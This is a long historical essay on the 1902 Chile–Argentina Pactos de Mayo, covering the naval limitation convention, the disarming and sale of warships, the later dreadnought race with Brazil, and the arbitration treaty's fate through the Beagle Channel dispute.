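Argentina's Congress also debated the pacts in secret. Páramo de Isleño writes that Joaquín V. González, the acting foreign minister, defended them in both chambers. He justified the choice of Britain as arbitrator by stressing the European character of Argentina's people and culture and the country's differences from the rest of South America. His supporters included former president Pellegrini and the jurist Luis María Drago. The only opponent in the Senate was Domingo Pérez, from the north-western province of Jujuy, who rejected the argument that Argentina had no interests in the Pacific. The debate was harsher in the Chamber of Deputies, where Adolfo Mujica and Rómulo Naón led the opposition.

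Estanislao Zeballos attacked the pacts in articles in his journal, the *Revista de Derecho, Historia y Letras*. Orso (2009), in *El clivaje cooperación*, quotes his 1902 complaint that Argentina had renounced extending and strengthening its "preponderance in South America". Zeballos wanted Argentina to use its growing wealth and its navy to influence the continent, but the pacts limited both the navy and where Argentina could use its influence.

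His later writing helps explain why he cared so much about the fleet. According to a biographical study by CARI, an Argentine foreign-policy institute, he argued in articles from 1908–10 that a well-armed country has a good chance of getting its way in diplomacy, while an unarmed one is at the mercy of its rivals, its supposed allies and even weaker neighbours. The articles were about Brazil, and he wrote them soon after losing his post as foreign minister, so they are an imperfect guide to what he thought in 1902. But the argument applies equally well to the naval convention.

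An editorial in *La Prensa* on 22 July made a more detailed case. Zegers reprinted long extracts from it without naming the writer, who may have been Zeballos. The writer claimed that Chile's diplomats had lulled Argentina's into concessions. First they had persuaded Argentina to give up its naval superiority and to let Britain settle any disagreement about it. When Argentines protested, Chile had agreed not to force the sale of Argentina's large ships, but only in return for Argentina's unconditional neutrality in the Pacific. The writer read the formula of 10 July as a promise that Argentina would own no more ships than it needed in the Atlantic and the River Plate, while Chile kept enough to dominate the Pacific.

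Zegers thought the editorial discredited the opponents in both countries, since each group believed the other side had won. But the two groups mainly objected to different losses. The Chileans objected that Argentina would keep the stronger fleet, and the Argentines objected that their country could no longer use that fleet to influence events in the Pacific. Both complaints could be true, at least for a Chilean who cared most about tonnage and an Argentine who cared most about Peru and Bolivia. A government that valued what it gained more than what it gave up could still think the exchange worthwhile.

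Argentina approved the naval convention by Law 4,093 of 30 July. The two governments exchanged ratifications in Santiago on 22 September, according to Dugini de De Cándido. They had agreed to exchange those for the naval convention within sixty days but took 117, so the year for reducing the fleets began almost two months later than planned.

### Was it the first arms limitation treaty?

The Argentine writer Rizzo Romano called the naval convention the first agreement of its kind between nations, and others have repeated the claim. Lawyers abroad took an interest in it, and the *American Journal of International Law* printed an English translation, *Convention between Chile and the Argentine Republic* (1907). The translation came from a paper sent to the British House of Commons that misprinted the date as 1892.

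But the United States and Britain had agreed to limit warships eighty-five years earlier. In April 1817 Richard Rush, the acting American secretary of state, and Charles Bagot, the British minister in Washington, exchanged notes limiting warships on the lakes between the United States and Canada, where the two navies had fought in the War of 1812. Each country could keep one vessel on Lake Ontario, two on the upper lakes and one on Lake Champlain. No vessel could exceed 100 tons or carry more than one eighteen-pound cannon. The two governments would dismantle their other warships there and build no more, and either could end the agreement with six months' notice. The American Senate approved it in 1818.

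The Rush–Bagot agreement was also more exact than the 1902 convention, because anyone could count the vessels and guns. Chile and Argentina were not the first countries to limit their arms by treaty.

Chile and Argentina may have been the first two rivals to limit their whole seagoing navies by agreement, without one having defeated the other. Their limits also covered ships still under construction in Europe. The earlier Rush-Bagot agreement limited only a few small vessels on inland waters and left Britain and the United States free to build whatever they liked for the oceans.

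## How the fleets were made equal and the new ships sold

### Equality measured how?

Chile and Argentina had until 22 September 1903 to bring their fleets to a "discreet equivalence", but the convention gave no method for comparing them. Two navies can match on one measure, such as tonnage, and differ greatly on others, such as guns or armour.

In an August 1902 manifesto, reprinted in *La paz chileno-arjentina*, the five Chilean deputies who opposed the pacts cited official reports that put the offensive power of the two fleets at 1 for Chile and 2.26 for Argentina. Private informants had told them that the figure was right and that the gap was wider, perhaps 1 to 4, if armour was also counted. The deputies did not name the reports or explain the calculation.

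They thought the pacts made such a gap impossible to close. Chile had agreed not to buy ships, and since the act of 10 July Argentina no longer had to sell any. They summed up the problem as "I have two, you four: I cannot buy and you cannot sell", and suggested that only Sancho Panza could judge it. They thought Edward VII, if the governments went to him, could only choose which ships to disarm.

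Disarming ships did not satisfy them either. They explained in a footnote that a navy disarms a ship by moving it to a sheltered place, taking off the crew and any stores that would spoil, and leaving a guard on board. The crew can then strengthen other ships. They added that a well-organised navy should be able to get a disarmed ship ready for war within twenty-four hours.

Julio Zegers accepted the figure of 2.26 only for the sake of argument. If Argentina was that far ahead, he replied, the danger came from ships it already had, and disarming some of them could only reduce that danger. Without the convention Chile would get its two battleships, but Argentina would get its two cruisers and probably the two battleships it was planning. He also claimed that Argentina could not put a disarmed ship back into service without the arbitrator's express permission.

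Zegers was right that the convention would not make Chile's position worse. But neither the convention nor the July act had a rule on re-arming, so he had no text to support him on permission, and the deputies were right to point out the gap.

The deputies' figure of 2.26 is harder to accept, because they also claimed that Chile's two new battleships would restore the balance even if Argentina received the *Rivadavia* and *Moreno*. If the existing Chilean and Argentine fleets were worth 1 and 2.26, the two battleships would have to be worth 1.26 more than the two Argentine cruisers, which is more than the whole Chilean fleet then in service. By displacement, the battleships exceeded the cruisers by only about 8,000 tons, roughly a third of the tonnage of Chile's three modern armoured ships. The official reports may have given great weight to new guns and armour, but the deputies did not provide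 enough detail to check this.

### The agreement of 9 January 1903

The two governments agreed on what equivalence meant less than four months after exchanging ratifications, so Britain never had to decide. The *American Journal of International Law* printed an English text of their agreement, *Agreement concluded and signed between the Argentine Republic and Chile* (1907), next to the convention.

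They did not adopt a formula. They simply named the ships to disarm: the battleship *Capitán Prat* for Chile, and the armoured cruisers *Garibaldi* and *Pueyrredón* for Argentina. Each ship had to lie moored in a port or basin, with only enough crew to look after the equipment that could not come off. Its owner had to land:

- all coal, powder and ammunition;
- the small guns;
- the torpedoes and torpedo tubes;
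- the searchlights and boats;
- all other stores.

The engines, armour and main guns stayed aboard, partly because the Argentine navy had no crane strong enough to lift out the cruisers' turrets. The owner could build a roof over the deck to protect the ship from the weather.

Either government could re-arm its ships after giving the other eighteen months' notice, the same notice required for adding to its navy. Neither needed the arbitrator's permission, so the safeguard was weaker than the one Zegers had described. But the safeguard was now in writing, and it did not depend on how quickly a crew could make a ship ready.

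The rule for the four unfinished ships was stricter. Chile and Argentina agreed to sell them at once. If they could not find a buyer, the yards could finish the ships, but neither country could add one to its fleet, even with eighteen months' notice. The governments also placed the ships at the disposal of Edward VII, and no ship could leave its yard unless both asked for its release after agreeing to a sale or some new arrangement.

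This closed a loophole in the convention. Under the notice clause alone, a government that failed to sell a ship could have announced an increase in its navy and collected the ship eighteen months later. It also gave Britain the new role of holding the ships for both sides, with no dispute to decide or terms to propose.

### A worked example

The table lists the main modern armoured ships. The displacements are those given earlier for the orders of 1887–1902, and the guns are those usually given for the ships as built. "Heavy guns" here means guns with a bore of at least 8 inches.

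| Country | Ship | Position in May 1902 | Tons | Heavy guns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | *Capitán Prat* | In service | 6,900 | Four 9.4-inch |
| Chile | *Esmeralda* | In service | 7,000 | Two 8-inch |
| Chile | *O'Higgins* | In service | 8,500 | Four 8-inch |
| Chile | *Constitución*, *Libertad* | On order | 12,000 each | Four 10-inch each |
| Argentina | *Garibaldi* | In service | 6,800 | Two 10-inch |
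| Argentina | *San Martín* | In service | 6,900 | Four 8-inch |
| Argentina | *Pueyrredón* | In service | 6,900 | Two 10-inch |
| Argentina | *General Belgrano* | In service | 6,900 | Two 10-inch |
| Argentina | *Rivadavia* | On order | 8,000 | One 10-inch, two 8-inch |
| Argentina | *Moreno* | On order | 8,000 | Four 8-inch |

Tonnage and the number of heavy guns are easiest to compare, but a fairer count also allows for shell weight, because a 10-inch gun does much more damage than an 8-inch gun. For shells of the same shape and material, weight is roughly proportional to the cube of the diameter. A 10-inch shell therefore weighs about (10 ÷ 8)³, or 1.95, times as much as an 8-inch shell, and a 9.4-inch shell weighs about 1.62 times as much.

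Without the new ships, Chile had four 9.4-inch and six 8-inch guns, and Argentina had six 10-inch and four 8-inch guns. If an 8-inch gun counts as 1, a 9.4-inch gun as 1.62 and a 10-inch gun as 1.95, Chile's total is about 12.5 and Argentina's is about 15.7, a ratio of 1 to 1.26 in Argentina's favour.

The next table repeats the calculation for the other cases. Each ratio is Argentina's strength divided by Chile's, so a figure below 1 means Chile was ahead.

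| Case | Tons, Chile and Argentina | Ratio | Heavy guns, Chile and Argentina | Ratio | Shell weight, Chile and Argentina | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ships on order delivered | 46,400 and 43,500 | 0.94 | 18 and 17 | 0.94 | 28.1 and 23.7 | 0.84 |
| None delivered | 22,400 and 27,500 | 1.23 | 10 and 10 | 1.00 | 12.5 and 15.7 | 1.26 |
| After the disarming of 1903 | 15,500 and 13,800 | 0.89 | 6 and 6 | 1.00 | 6.0 and 7.9 | 1.32 |

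After the disarming, Chile had more tonnage, Argentina had the greater weight of shell, and the two had the same number of heavy guns. None of these figures comes close to the deputies' 2.26. Each government could therefore tell its Congress that it had not accepted an inferior fleet.

The comparison also depends on which ships are counted. The table leaves out the *Libertad* and *Independencia*, small battleships that Argentina had bought for its rivers and coast. (Chile's unfinished *Libertad* was a different and much larger ship.) Each displaced 2,300 tons and carried two 9.4-inch guns. Including them turns Chile's lead in tonnage after the disarming into an Argentine lead of 1 to 1.19, and raises the ratio for shell weight to 1 to 2.4. Chile could argue for counting them because they had heavy guns, and Argentina could argue against it because they were too small to cross the ocean and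 fight in the Pacific.

The cutoff for a heavy gun matters just as much in the first case. Chile's *Constitución* and *Libertad* each carried fourteen 7.5-inch guns besides their main guns. Lowering the cutoff from 8 inches to 7.5 would give Chile 46 heavy guns instead of 18 with everything delivered, while Argentina would still have 17. This may be part of what the five deputies meant when they said the battleships would restore the balance. Argentina's two planned battleships would have added up to 32,000 tons and given it a lead of 1 to 1.63.

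If all cruisers and battleships are counted, the agreement made the fleets less equal. Lacoste's totals for the ships in service in May 1902 give a tonnage ratio of 1 to 0.91 in Chile's favour. Subtracting the three disarmed ships leaves Chile with 35,940 tons and Argentina with 25,290, or 1 to 0.70. The negotiators must have been thinking mainly about the modern armoured ships, because otherwise Argentina would have had no reason to disarm two ships for Chile's one.

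Disarming just one of those ships would have brought the fleets closer to equality in tonnage and shell weight than the actual agreement did. If Argentina had disarmed only the *Garibaldi* and Chile nothing, the fleets would have had 22,400 and 20,700 tons, and the shell weights would have been 12.5 and 11.8, though Chile would have had ten heavy guns to Argentina's eight. But Argentina would have been the only country to take a ship out of service, and Argentine opponents of the pacts were already complaining that their country was giving up its naval superiority. Chile's disarming of the *Prat*, its only battleship, probably made the agreement easier for Argentina to accept.

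### Selling the four ships

The governments had allowed two extra months for finding buyers, which was far too little time. They sold none of the four ships until December 1903, more than eighteen months after signing the pacts.

The pacts themselves caused part of the delay. Ratification took until September 1902, the convention ruled out Peru as a buyer, and after January 1903 neither government could release a ship without the other's agreement.

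Finding a buyer was harder still. Few countries could afford a battleship, and most of those preferred to build their own designs at home. The Chilean ships were especially awkward for the Royal Navy because they had 10-inch guns and fairly light armour, while British battleships normally carried 12-inch guns. The Chilean ships were also unfinished. Armstrong launched the *Constitución* on 12 January 1903 and Vickers launched the *Libertad* three days later, just after the agreement on disarming.

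On 2 March 1903 Gibson Bowles, a member of the House of Commons, asked the prime minister, Arthur Balfour, about the ships. According to Hansard (1903), the record of debates in Parliament, Bowles said that two battleships of the latest type, together costing about £2,200,000, were now for sale. He asked whether the government had considered what would happen to Britain's naval lead if a foreign power bought them, and what it would do to prevent this.

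The government waited another nine months. By then Russia and Japan were close to war over Manchuria and Korea, and both were looking for ships they could use quickly. Naval historians generally think Britain bought the two battleships to keep them from Russia, which Japan, Britain's ally since January 1902, had particular reason to fear. Japan had also shown interest in the ships. Britain bought the pair on 3 December 1903 for £2,432,000 and renamed the *Constitución* HMS *Swiftsure* and the *Libertad* HMS *Triumph*. The British king had been holding the ships on behalf of Chile and Argentina, and both countries had to agree to their release.

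The Argentine cruisers were in Genoa, where Ansaldo had almost finished them. Russia negotiated for them too, but the talks failed over the price. Japan bought both at the end of December for about £1,530,000 and renamed the *Rivadavia* the *Kasuga* and the *Moreno* the *Nisshin*. They left Genoa early in January 1904 and reached Japan on 16 February, about a week after the war began.

| Ships | Buyer | Date | Price | Price per ton |
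|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Constitución* and *Libertad* | Britain | 3 December 1903 | £2,432,000 | £101 |
| *Rivadavia* and *Moreno* | Japan | End of December 1903 | £1,530,000 | £96 |

Where separate prices are known, the ships that Chile and Argentina had bought in the 1890s cost between £73 and £80 a ton. The later ships had better guns and armour, so the prices are not strictly comparable, but neither country seems to have sold cheaply. Chile also recovered a sum equal to about four-fifths of the £3,000,000 that its Congress had voted for arms in January 1902. The crisis in East Asia helped both countries greatly. If Russia and Japan had settled their quarrel in 1903, the four ships might have stayed in the yards much longer, costing money every month.

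The sales came up again in the House of Commons on 6 June 1905. William Randal Cremer, a campaigner for arbitration who had won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1903, asked Balfour about two South American governments that had agreed to arbitrate their disputes and had since sold several warships. He had heard they wanted to sell the rest. According to Hansard (1905), Balfour replied that Chile had sold two ships in Britain and Argentina had sold two to Japan. Balfour knew of no plan to sell any others and had no objection to presenting the arbitration treaty to the House.

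Cremer's question made it sound as if the arbitration treaty had led to the sales. Balfour did not correct him, and in his reported answer he did not mention the naval convention, the agreement that had required the two countries to give up the ships. He also left out that his own government had bought the Chilean pair.

### How each side could check the other

Neither the convention nor the 1903 agreement gave Chile or Argentina a right to inspect the other's ships. They hardly needed one for the four new ships, because a battleship takes many months to build and cannot leave a yard unseen. These ships were in large commercial yards in Britain and Italy, and the builders could not release them without approval from both governments and the British king. Once Britain and Japan had taken delivery, each government knew that the other could not get its ships back by breaking the agreement.

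Chile and Argentina still owned the disarmed ships, which kept their main guns. Another country's diplomats could see whether a cruiser was at its moorings, had its boats and searchlights, or was taking on coal, but they could not easily tell from the shore whether all its ammunition had been removed.

Argentina also published a good deal about its own navy. In *Memoria del Ministerio de Marina*, his annual report to Congress, the navy minister, Captain Onofre Betbeder (1904), confirmed that the government had disposed of the *Rivadavia* and *Moreno* under the treaties with Chile. He named the ships in full service and the two naval bases where the others were moored. He also reported that 3,721 men were in service on 31 March 1904, including 531 apprentices in the navy's schools. Any foreign legation in Buenos Aires could compare these statements with what it saw.

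His report shows that Argentina disarmed more than it had promised. During the year it kept only three cruisers in full service, the *Buenos Aires*, *Nueve de Julio* and *Veinticinco de Mayo*, none of which had side armour. It moored the *San Martín* and *General Belgrano* with reduced crews, although the agreement allowed it to keep them armed. Betbeder explained that the navy could not afford to run many ships or hold large manoeuvres, so it kept a small division at sea for a year to train conscripts and then replaced it with another.

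Chilean officers saw some of this for themselves. When the cruisers *Chacabuco* and *Blanco Encalada* brought a Chilean delegation to Buenos Aires, the Argentine division met them at the mouth of the River Plate and escorted them to the port. This was a courtesy visit, not an inspection, but it gave the Chileans a good look at the ships Argentina had in service.

The same report partly supports the five Chilean deputies. Maintenance crews looked after the moored ships, and inspectors checked the guns of those outside the active squadron. Betbeder told Congress that the mobilisation two years earlier had proved that reservists could help ready the whole fleet in a short time, though he did not say how many days. But the navy would have needed many more men than it had at sea. Two crews as large as the one that brought the *Garibaldi* from Italy would have taken nearly a third of everyone in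 service, and calling up reservists to replace them would have been hard to hide.

If Argentina had secretly re-armed both cruisers while the *Prat* was still laid up, though, its lead in modern armoured tonnage would have grown to 27,500 tons against Chile's 15,500, or 1 to 1.77. If the deputies were right that a good navy could make a disarmed ship ready in a day, Chile could have had the *Prat* back almost as quickly. That would have reduced the ratio to 1 to 1.23, its level in May 1902, before the two countries agreed to disarm any ships. The danger would have been greatest in the short time before Chile noticed, and Chile would have had to find a trained crew for the *Prat* quickly.

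Smaller changes were harder to judge, because the notice clause did not define an increase in armaments. The Argentine navy fitted extra sights and gunners' platforms on the *San Martín* and *General Belgrano*, which probably made their guns more effective without adding tonnage or guns. It also received torpedo equipment it had ordered from Europe. The five deputies had feared that Chile would need British permission for improvements like these, but Argentina made them and reported them openly to Congress.

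## How long the limits lasted and what survived them

The naval limits in the Pactos de Mayo ended in 1907, and the arbitration treaty ended in 1972. Chile and Argentina have never fought a war, though they came within hours of one in December 1978. People who say the pacts held may mean that the navies kept to their limits, that the governments kept taking disputes to an arbitrator, or that the countries stayed at peace.

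### The navies from 1903 to 1908

Both governments kept the naval limits, according to *The 'Loose Dreadnoughts'* (Erhart, 2019), a thesis on the region's later battleships. Neither ordered a cruiser or battleship between the signing of the pacts and 1910, so both still depended on the armoured ships they had bought in the 1890s.

The limits did not cover upkeep, and Argentina neglected its fleet, running its ships with skeleton crews who got little training at sea. In his report for 1909, the British minister in Buenos Aires wrote that in recent target practice the shells had barely left the guns before dropping into the sea. Chile was short of money after an earthquake in 1906 and a fall in nitrate prices in 1907, but a British naval officer remarked in 1908 that it still maintained its navy meticulously. Chile was therefore probably in a better position by then than a list of the two fleets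 would suggest, without having got there by buying anything the convention restricted.

Garay thinks the limits also reduced Chile's influence abroad. When Panama broke away from Colombia in November 1903 with American support, Chile sent a cruiser but could not help Colombia, which he attributes to Chile's reduced fleet. This seems doubtful, because Chile's two new battleships were still unfinished in British yards that month, and even with them its navy would have been far smaller than that of the United States.

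### How the convention ended

Historians disagree about how the limits ended. Garay writes that Argentina's Congress denounced them in 1908 to rearm against Brazil. Ventura De Marco (2023), in *Percepción de amenazas y estrategias de equilibrio*, describes a limit that lasted five years. Erhart also writes that the limits ran until 1907, but adds that by 1906 both governments were inclined to cancel them early.

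The dates suggest that the limits expired rather than being ended by denunciation. The notice clause applied for five years, which ended on 28 May 1907 if counted from the signing, or on 22 September 1907 if counted from the exchange of ratifications. Argentina's Chamber of Deputies did not vote for new battleships until August 1908. A denunciation in 1908 would have come too late to cut the five years short, although it might have ended some other obligation, such as the 1903 rules for re-arming the disarmed ships. Garay does not cite a document that would settle the point.

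By 1906 neither government had much to gain from ending the convention early. In March a Santiago newspaper reported that Argentina planned to buy battleships of 14,000 tons and ten destroyers at £70,000 each. If Argentina had given Chile notice that month, the eighteen-month notice period would have ended in September 1907, when the convention's five-year term was over anyway.

### Brazil's battleships

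In 1906 Argentina was worried about a threat from Brazil, which was not a party to the pacts. The race of the 1890s had left Brazil with the weakest of the three navies, at about 28,700 tons to Chile's 36,900 and Argentina's 34,400. Its ships were also older, and after a naval revolt in 1893–94 the army distrusted the navy and opposed spending on it. But in December 1904, with income from coffee and rubber rising, Brazil's Congress approved a large naval building programme.

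Garay adds that Brazilians felt humiliated when sailors from the German gunboat *Panther* came ashore in 1905 to seize deserters and Brazil could not stop them. The incident may have strengthened support for the navy, but Congress had already approved the programme.

Brazil first ordered three battleships of about 13,000 tons, each with twelve 10-inch guns. Argentina had only six guns of that size in its armoured fleet. In November 1906 its foreign minister, Manuel Montes de Oca, said that any one of the new ships could destroy the Argentine and Chilean navies together. He was probably exaggerating, but Argentina had good reason to fear a blockade. It exported about 80 per cent of its grain and beef, mostly through the River Plate, and the Brazilian ships were just shallow enough to enter the estuary.

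Britain had meanwhile completed HMS *Dreadnought*, whose uniform armament of heavy guns made earlier battleships obsolete. Brazil abandoned its first design and in 1907 ordered two ships of the new type, with a third to follow. *O despertar da rivalidade* (Saiani and Grejo, 2017) describes the Brazilian programme as the catalyst for one of the most delicate periods in relations with Argentina.

Brazil said it was only replacing what it had lost in its civil conflicts. William Buchanan, the American who had cast the deciding votes on the Puna de Atacama, gathered Brazil's arguments in 1906. Brazil had not questioned Argentina's motives when Argentina bought ships and built a naval port, so it could not see why Argentina should question Brazil's. This was a security dilemma much like the earlier one between Argentina and Chile. The Argentine government told the British minister that it would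 buy ships if Brazil kept its new ones and give them up if Brazil did.

Argentina could not match Brazil's navy without leaving Chile's far behind, but a navy only equal to Chile's would have been too weak to resist Brazil. After 1907, Argentina also no longer had to warn Chile before buying warships.

### The dreadnought orders

Argentina hesitated for two years. Ernesto Tornquist, the banker who had worked for peace with Chile in 1902, campaigned against new battleships, and Congress ended its session in January 1907 without voting on them. The Chamber of Deputies approved a programme by 72 votes to 13 in August 1908. The Senate rejected it in November, but approved it on 17 December after Argentina failed to buy one of Brazil's ships. Ventura De Marco concludes that Argentina was copying Brazil to restore the earlier balance.

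Chile's Congress turned down the navy's first request in 1908, but it authorised a loan of £4.48 million in 1910, after Argentina had placed its orders.

| Country | Dreadnoughts | Ordered | Tons each | Price | What happened to them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | *Minas Geraes*, *São Paulo* | 1907 | About 19,000 | Part of about £4.2 million | Reached Brazil in 1910 |
| Argentina | *Rivadavia*, *Moreno* | January 1910 | About 27,500 | Up to £2.2 million each | Reached Argentina in 1915 |
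| Chile | *Almirante Latorre*, *Almirante Cochrane* | November 1911, July 1912 | About 28,000 | Part of about £7 million | Britain bought both during the First World War and sold the *Latorre* back in 1920 |

Argentina named its new ships after the two cruisers it had sold to Japan. Each new ship displaced about as much as all four of Argentina's 1902 armoured cruisers together.

Ventura De Marco also found documents showing that Argentina spied on the construction of the Brazilian and Chilean ships. Earlier, in 1903, Argentina and Chile could largely rely on what their diplomats could see in port and what each other's navies published.

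### Attempts at a three-way limit

In 1906 Tornquist proposed that Brazil keep one of its three planned battleships and sell one each to Argentina and Chile. The Baron of Rio Branco, Brazil's foreign minister, rejected this almost at once, as did Montes de Oca and the Argentine president. The United States also urged Brazil to stop building. Rio Branco replied that giving in would reduce Brazil to the position of Cuba, where the United States had a right to intervene.

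In mid-1908 Estanislao Zeballos, who had succeeded Montes de Oca, wanted Congress to support a demand that Brazil hand over one of its dreadnoughts or face invasion. The plan leaked to the press and he had to resign. That year Chile's foreign minister had offered Zeballos a defensive alliance with a clause limiting the navies. Garay says that Argentina refused because it did not want to include Brazil.

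In March 1911 President Roque Sáenz Peña of Argentina sent an envoy to Rio de Janeiro, and Argentina and Brazil made a gentlemen's agreement that each would give up its third dreadnought. Rio Branco suggested including Chile in the naval balance, but Argentina thought this would offend Peru. Despite the agreement, Brazil had a third dreadnought built in Britain, sold it to the Ottoman Empire in 1913 and ordered another in May 1914.

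Chile tried again in July 1914. It had not found a loan for its second dreadnought, and its customs revenue was falling, so its cabinet decided to propose that each country keep only one dreadnought. It approached Brazil first. By October, with Europe at war, the Brazilian foreign minister had still not replied.

The question of limits returned in 1923 at the Pan-American conference in Santiago. *A diplomacia dos armamentos em Santiago* (Garcia, 2003) covers Brazil's handling of it. President Marcelo de Alvear of Argentina set aside Chile's proposal, saying it might offend smaller countries, and Argentina, Brazil and Chile did not agree on limits.

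Brazil had less reason to bargain in 1906 than Chile and Argentina had in 1902. Chile and Argentina had each been waiting for new ships and could give them up together, while Brazil would have given up its own ships in return for a promise that Argentina would not order any. With a third country involved, each government also had another possible reason to object, since Argentina cared about Peru's reaction as well as the number of ships.

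### The arbitration treaty in use

The arbitration treaty renewed automatically every ten years, but for decades the two governments made little use of it. They agreed in 1915 and again in 1938 to take a dispute over islands near the Beagle Channel to arbitration, but carried out neither agreement. The 1966 award on the border south of the River Palena seems to have been the first under the treaty.

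That dispute came from a mistake in the 1902 award. The British tribunal had expected the border to follow the River Encuentro to a source on the slopes of a mountain called Cerro Virgen, but the river rises elsewhere. On 15 September 1964, Chile asked Britain to arbitrate, and Argentina agreed in November.

The two governments could not agree on what to ask the arbitrator, so under the treaty Britain set the question, in its *Agreement for Arbitration (Compromiso)* (1965). A court was to decide to what extent, "if any", the border between two numbered posts had remained unsettled since the 1902 award, and where it ran on a proper reading of that award. The words "if any" allowed either country to argue that the border there was already settled. The court's three members were the lawyer Lord McNair, the geographer Laurence Kirwan and an army officer, Brigadier Papworth. Their decision would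 bind both countries, with no appeal except the limited revision that the 1902 treaty allowed.

Chile and Argentina also promised to try to prevent incidents near the disputed stretch. In November 1965, while the court was considering the case, Argentine border guards killed a Chilean police lieutenant, Hernán Merino, near Laguna del Desierto, several hundred kilometres farther south. The arbitration continued, and both countries accepted the court's decision to divide the Palena area between them.

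### The Beagle Channel award

The Beagle Channel runs along the southern side of Tierra del Fuego, with three small islands, Picton, Nueva and Lennox, at its eastern end. The treaty of 1881 had given Chile all the islands south of the channel down to Cape Horn, so ownership of these three depended largely on where the channel ran. Chile held that it continued east, north of all three, while Argentina held that it turned south before reaching them. The islands had few inhabitants, but owning them mattered more by the 1970s, when coastal states were claiming rights over the sea up to 200 nautical miles from their shores.

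Chile invoked the 1902 treaty, which named Britain as arbitrator, on its own in December 1967. Argentina objected, partly because it had a dispute with Britain over the Falkland Islands. In July 1971 the three governments agreed on a court of five judges from the International Court of Justice. Britain remained the arbitrator and would appoint the judges, but it could only accept or reject their decision as a whole, which left it almost no influence over the result.

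Argentina gave notice on 11 March 1972 that it would end the arbitration treaty. The treaty lapsed on 22 September, exactly seventy years after the exchange of ratifications, but continued to govern the Beagle case. In April 1972 the two countries signed a new treaty under which either could take future disputes to the International Court of Justice.

The British government announced the Beagle award, which gave Chile all three islands, on 2 May 1977. Argentina had nine months to comply, but on 25 January 1978 it declared the award null. It accused the judges of misreading the 1881 treaty and making historical and geographical errors, among other faults. The 1902 treaty did not let a losing government annul an award by itself. Five Chilean deputies had warned in 1902 that nobody could make Argentina obey an arbitrator, and Chile now had no legal means to enforce the award.

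### Did the pacts divide the oceans?

In the Beagle case the two countries also argued over the explanatory act of 10 July 1902, which said that Chile needed its ships for the Pacific and Argentina needed its own for the Atlantic and the River Plate. Argentina claimed that this confirmed a general division, with Chile in the Pacific and Argentina in the Atlantic, and placed the boundary between the oceans at Cape Horn. The three islands lie east of the cape, so by Argentina's argument they were in the Atlantic and could not be Chilean.

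Chile replied that the pacts were not a border treaty and did not define where one ocean ended and the other began. The text supports Chile, because the act was about the size of the fleets. Argentina could fairly point out that the two ministers had described the Pacific as Chile's "permanent destiny", an odd phrase if they meant only to limit the fleets. But a statement of where a navy should operate does not decide who owns an island, especially when an earlier treaty deals with the islands directly. The judges based their award mainly on the text of that earlier treaty, signed in 1881.

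### The crisis of 1978 and the treaty of 1984

After Argentina rejected the award, the two governments negotiated through most of 1978 without agreeing. Chile wanted to take the dispute to the International Court of Justice under the 1972 treaty. Argentina's military government warned that it would treat this as a cause for war.

The Argentine junta ordered its forces to seize islands near Cape Horn on 22 December 1978. Bad weather delayed the fleet, and the junta called off the operation after Pope John Paul II offered to send an envoy. On 8 January 1979, in Montevideo, the two governments asked the Pope to mediate and promised not to use force. His envoy, Cardinal Antonio Samorè, could suggest terms but not impose them, so his role was closer to Britain's role in the 1902 naval talks than to its role as arbitrator of the border.

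The Pope proposed a settlement in December 1980. Chile accepted it, but Argentina did not. The junta lost power after Britain defeated it in the Falklands in 1982, and the elected president, Raúl Alfonsín, put a revised agreement to a referendum in November 1984. About four-fifths of voters supported it, and the two countries signed a treaty of peace and friendship on 29 November.

Chile kept all the islands the judges had awarded it. Argentina got most of the sea to the east, and the two countries agreed that their maritime boundary south of Cape Horn would follow the cape's meridian. Argentina thus secured much of what it had wanted from the idea of two separate oceans, through an agreed boundary rather than wording about fleets.

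The 1984 treaty also required Chile and Argentina once again to try conciliation and then, if necessary, arbitration. In 1991 they agreed to arbitrate the border at Laguna del Desierto, where Merino had died. This time they chose five Latin American jurists, who had to interpret Edward VII's award of 1902. In 1994 the tribunal gave Argentina the whole disputed area. Chile asked it to reconsider, lost again and complied.

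### What failed first

The naval limits were the first part of the pacts to fail, though there is no evidence in the record that either country cheated. The limits expired just as Brazil was building ships that made equality between Chile and Argentina almost irrelevant. A longer term might have slowed Argentina's response to Brazil, but Argentina could still have responded after giving eighteen months' notice.

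Peace between Chile and Argentina did not depend on those limits staying in force. In April 1914, Chile had two dreadnoughts under construction and Argentina's two were nearly ready. That month, the newspaper of Chile's main conservative party asked why the country needed such a ship when it was on good terms with its neighbours.

The arbitration treaty lasted much longer than the naval limits, but Argentina refused to comply the first time it lost a case it considered vital. The treaty lapsed in 1972 but still covered the Beagle case, and Argentina was still bound by the result, so the lapse did not cause the refusal. In 1978 the two countries had a valid award and a standing agreement to use an international court, but they still needed a mediator to prevent a war.

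## Why the settlement held: the explanations tested

Chile and Argentina kept to their naval limits until 1907, obeyed the British award and stayed at peace. Historians and people who lived through the crisis have given several reasons. Most of these explain why the two governments signed in May 1902, but the governments may have kept the agreement for other reasons.

### The explanations and who holds them

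Roca and the American minister William Lord thought the race ended because it had damaged both countries' credit. Garay largely agrees, concluding that the spending had become unsustainable for Chile and Argentina and, above all, for the British banks that had lent to them. Lacoste gauges the burden by dividing each navy's tonnage by its country's population. For 1900, he gets 33 kilograms of warship per inhabitant for Chile, 26 for Britain and 22 for Argentina. He puts the Chilean and Argentine fleets at 100,000 tons each, which seems high, but even the 47,804 tons that Cáceres gives for Chile in 1902 come to about 16 kilograms per inhabitant, more than France had.

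Another explanation is that Britain made the two governments stop. British banks had lent to both, British merchants traded with both, British yards were building Chile's battleships, and a British tribunal was about to decide the border. No other country could put so much pressure on both sides. Garay writes that two London banks feared a default and in March 1902 pressed the British government to halt the purchases of ships. The banks were Baring, which was strong in Buenos Aires, and Rothschild, which was strong in Santiago. Garay's source for their role is a book by the Argentine military historians Lauro Nono and Fabián Brown.

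Heinsfeld ties the naval race directly to the border. While nobody knew where the border ran, each country suspected the other of wanting more territory and kept improving its defences. On this view, a binding decision on the border would remove the main reason for buying ships.

In his encyclopedia article *May Pacts (1902)*, William Sater considers the agreement on spheres of influence, in which each country recognised that the other dominated its own coast, more significant than the rough equality of the fleets. Garay treats Chile's freedom to act in the Pacific as something Argentina conceded in return for keeping the stronger ocean-going navy. During the race, the Valparaíso newspaper *El Heraldo* had also connected the two issues, writing that Argentina's arms would threaten Chile for as long as Argentina kept interfering in the Pacific.

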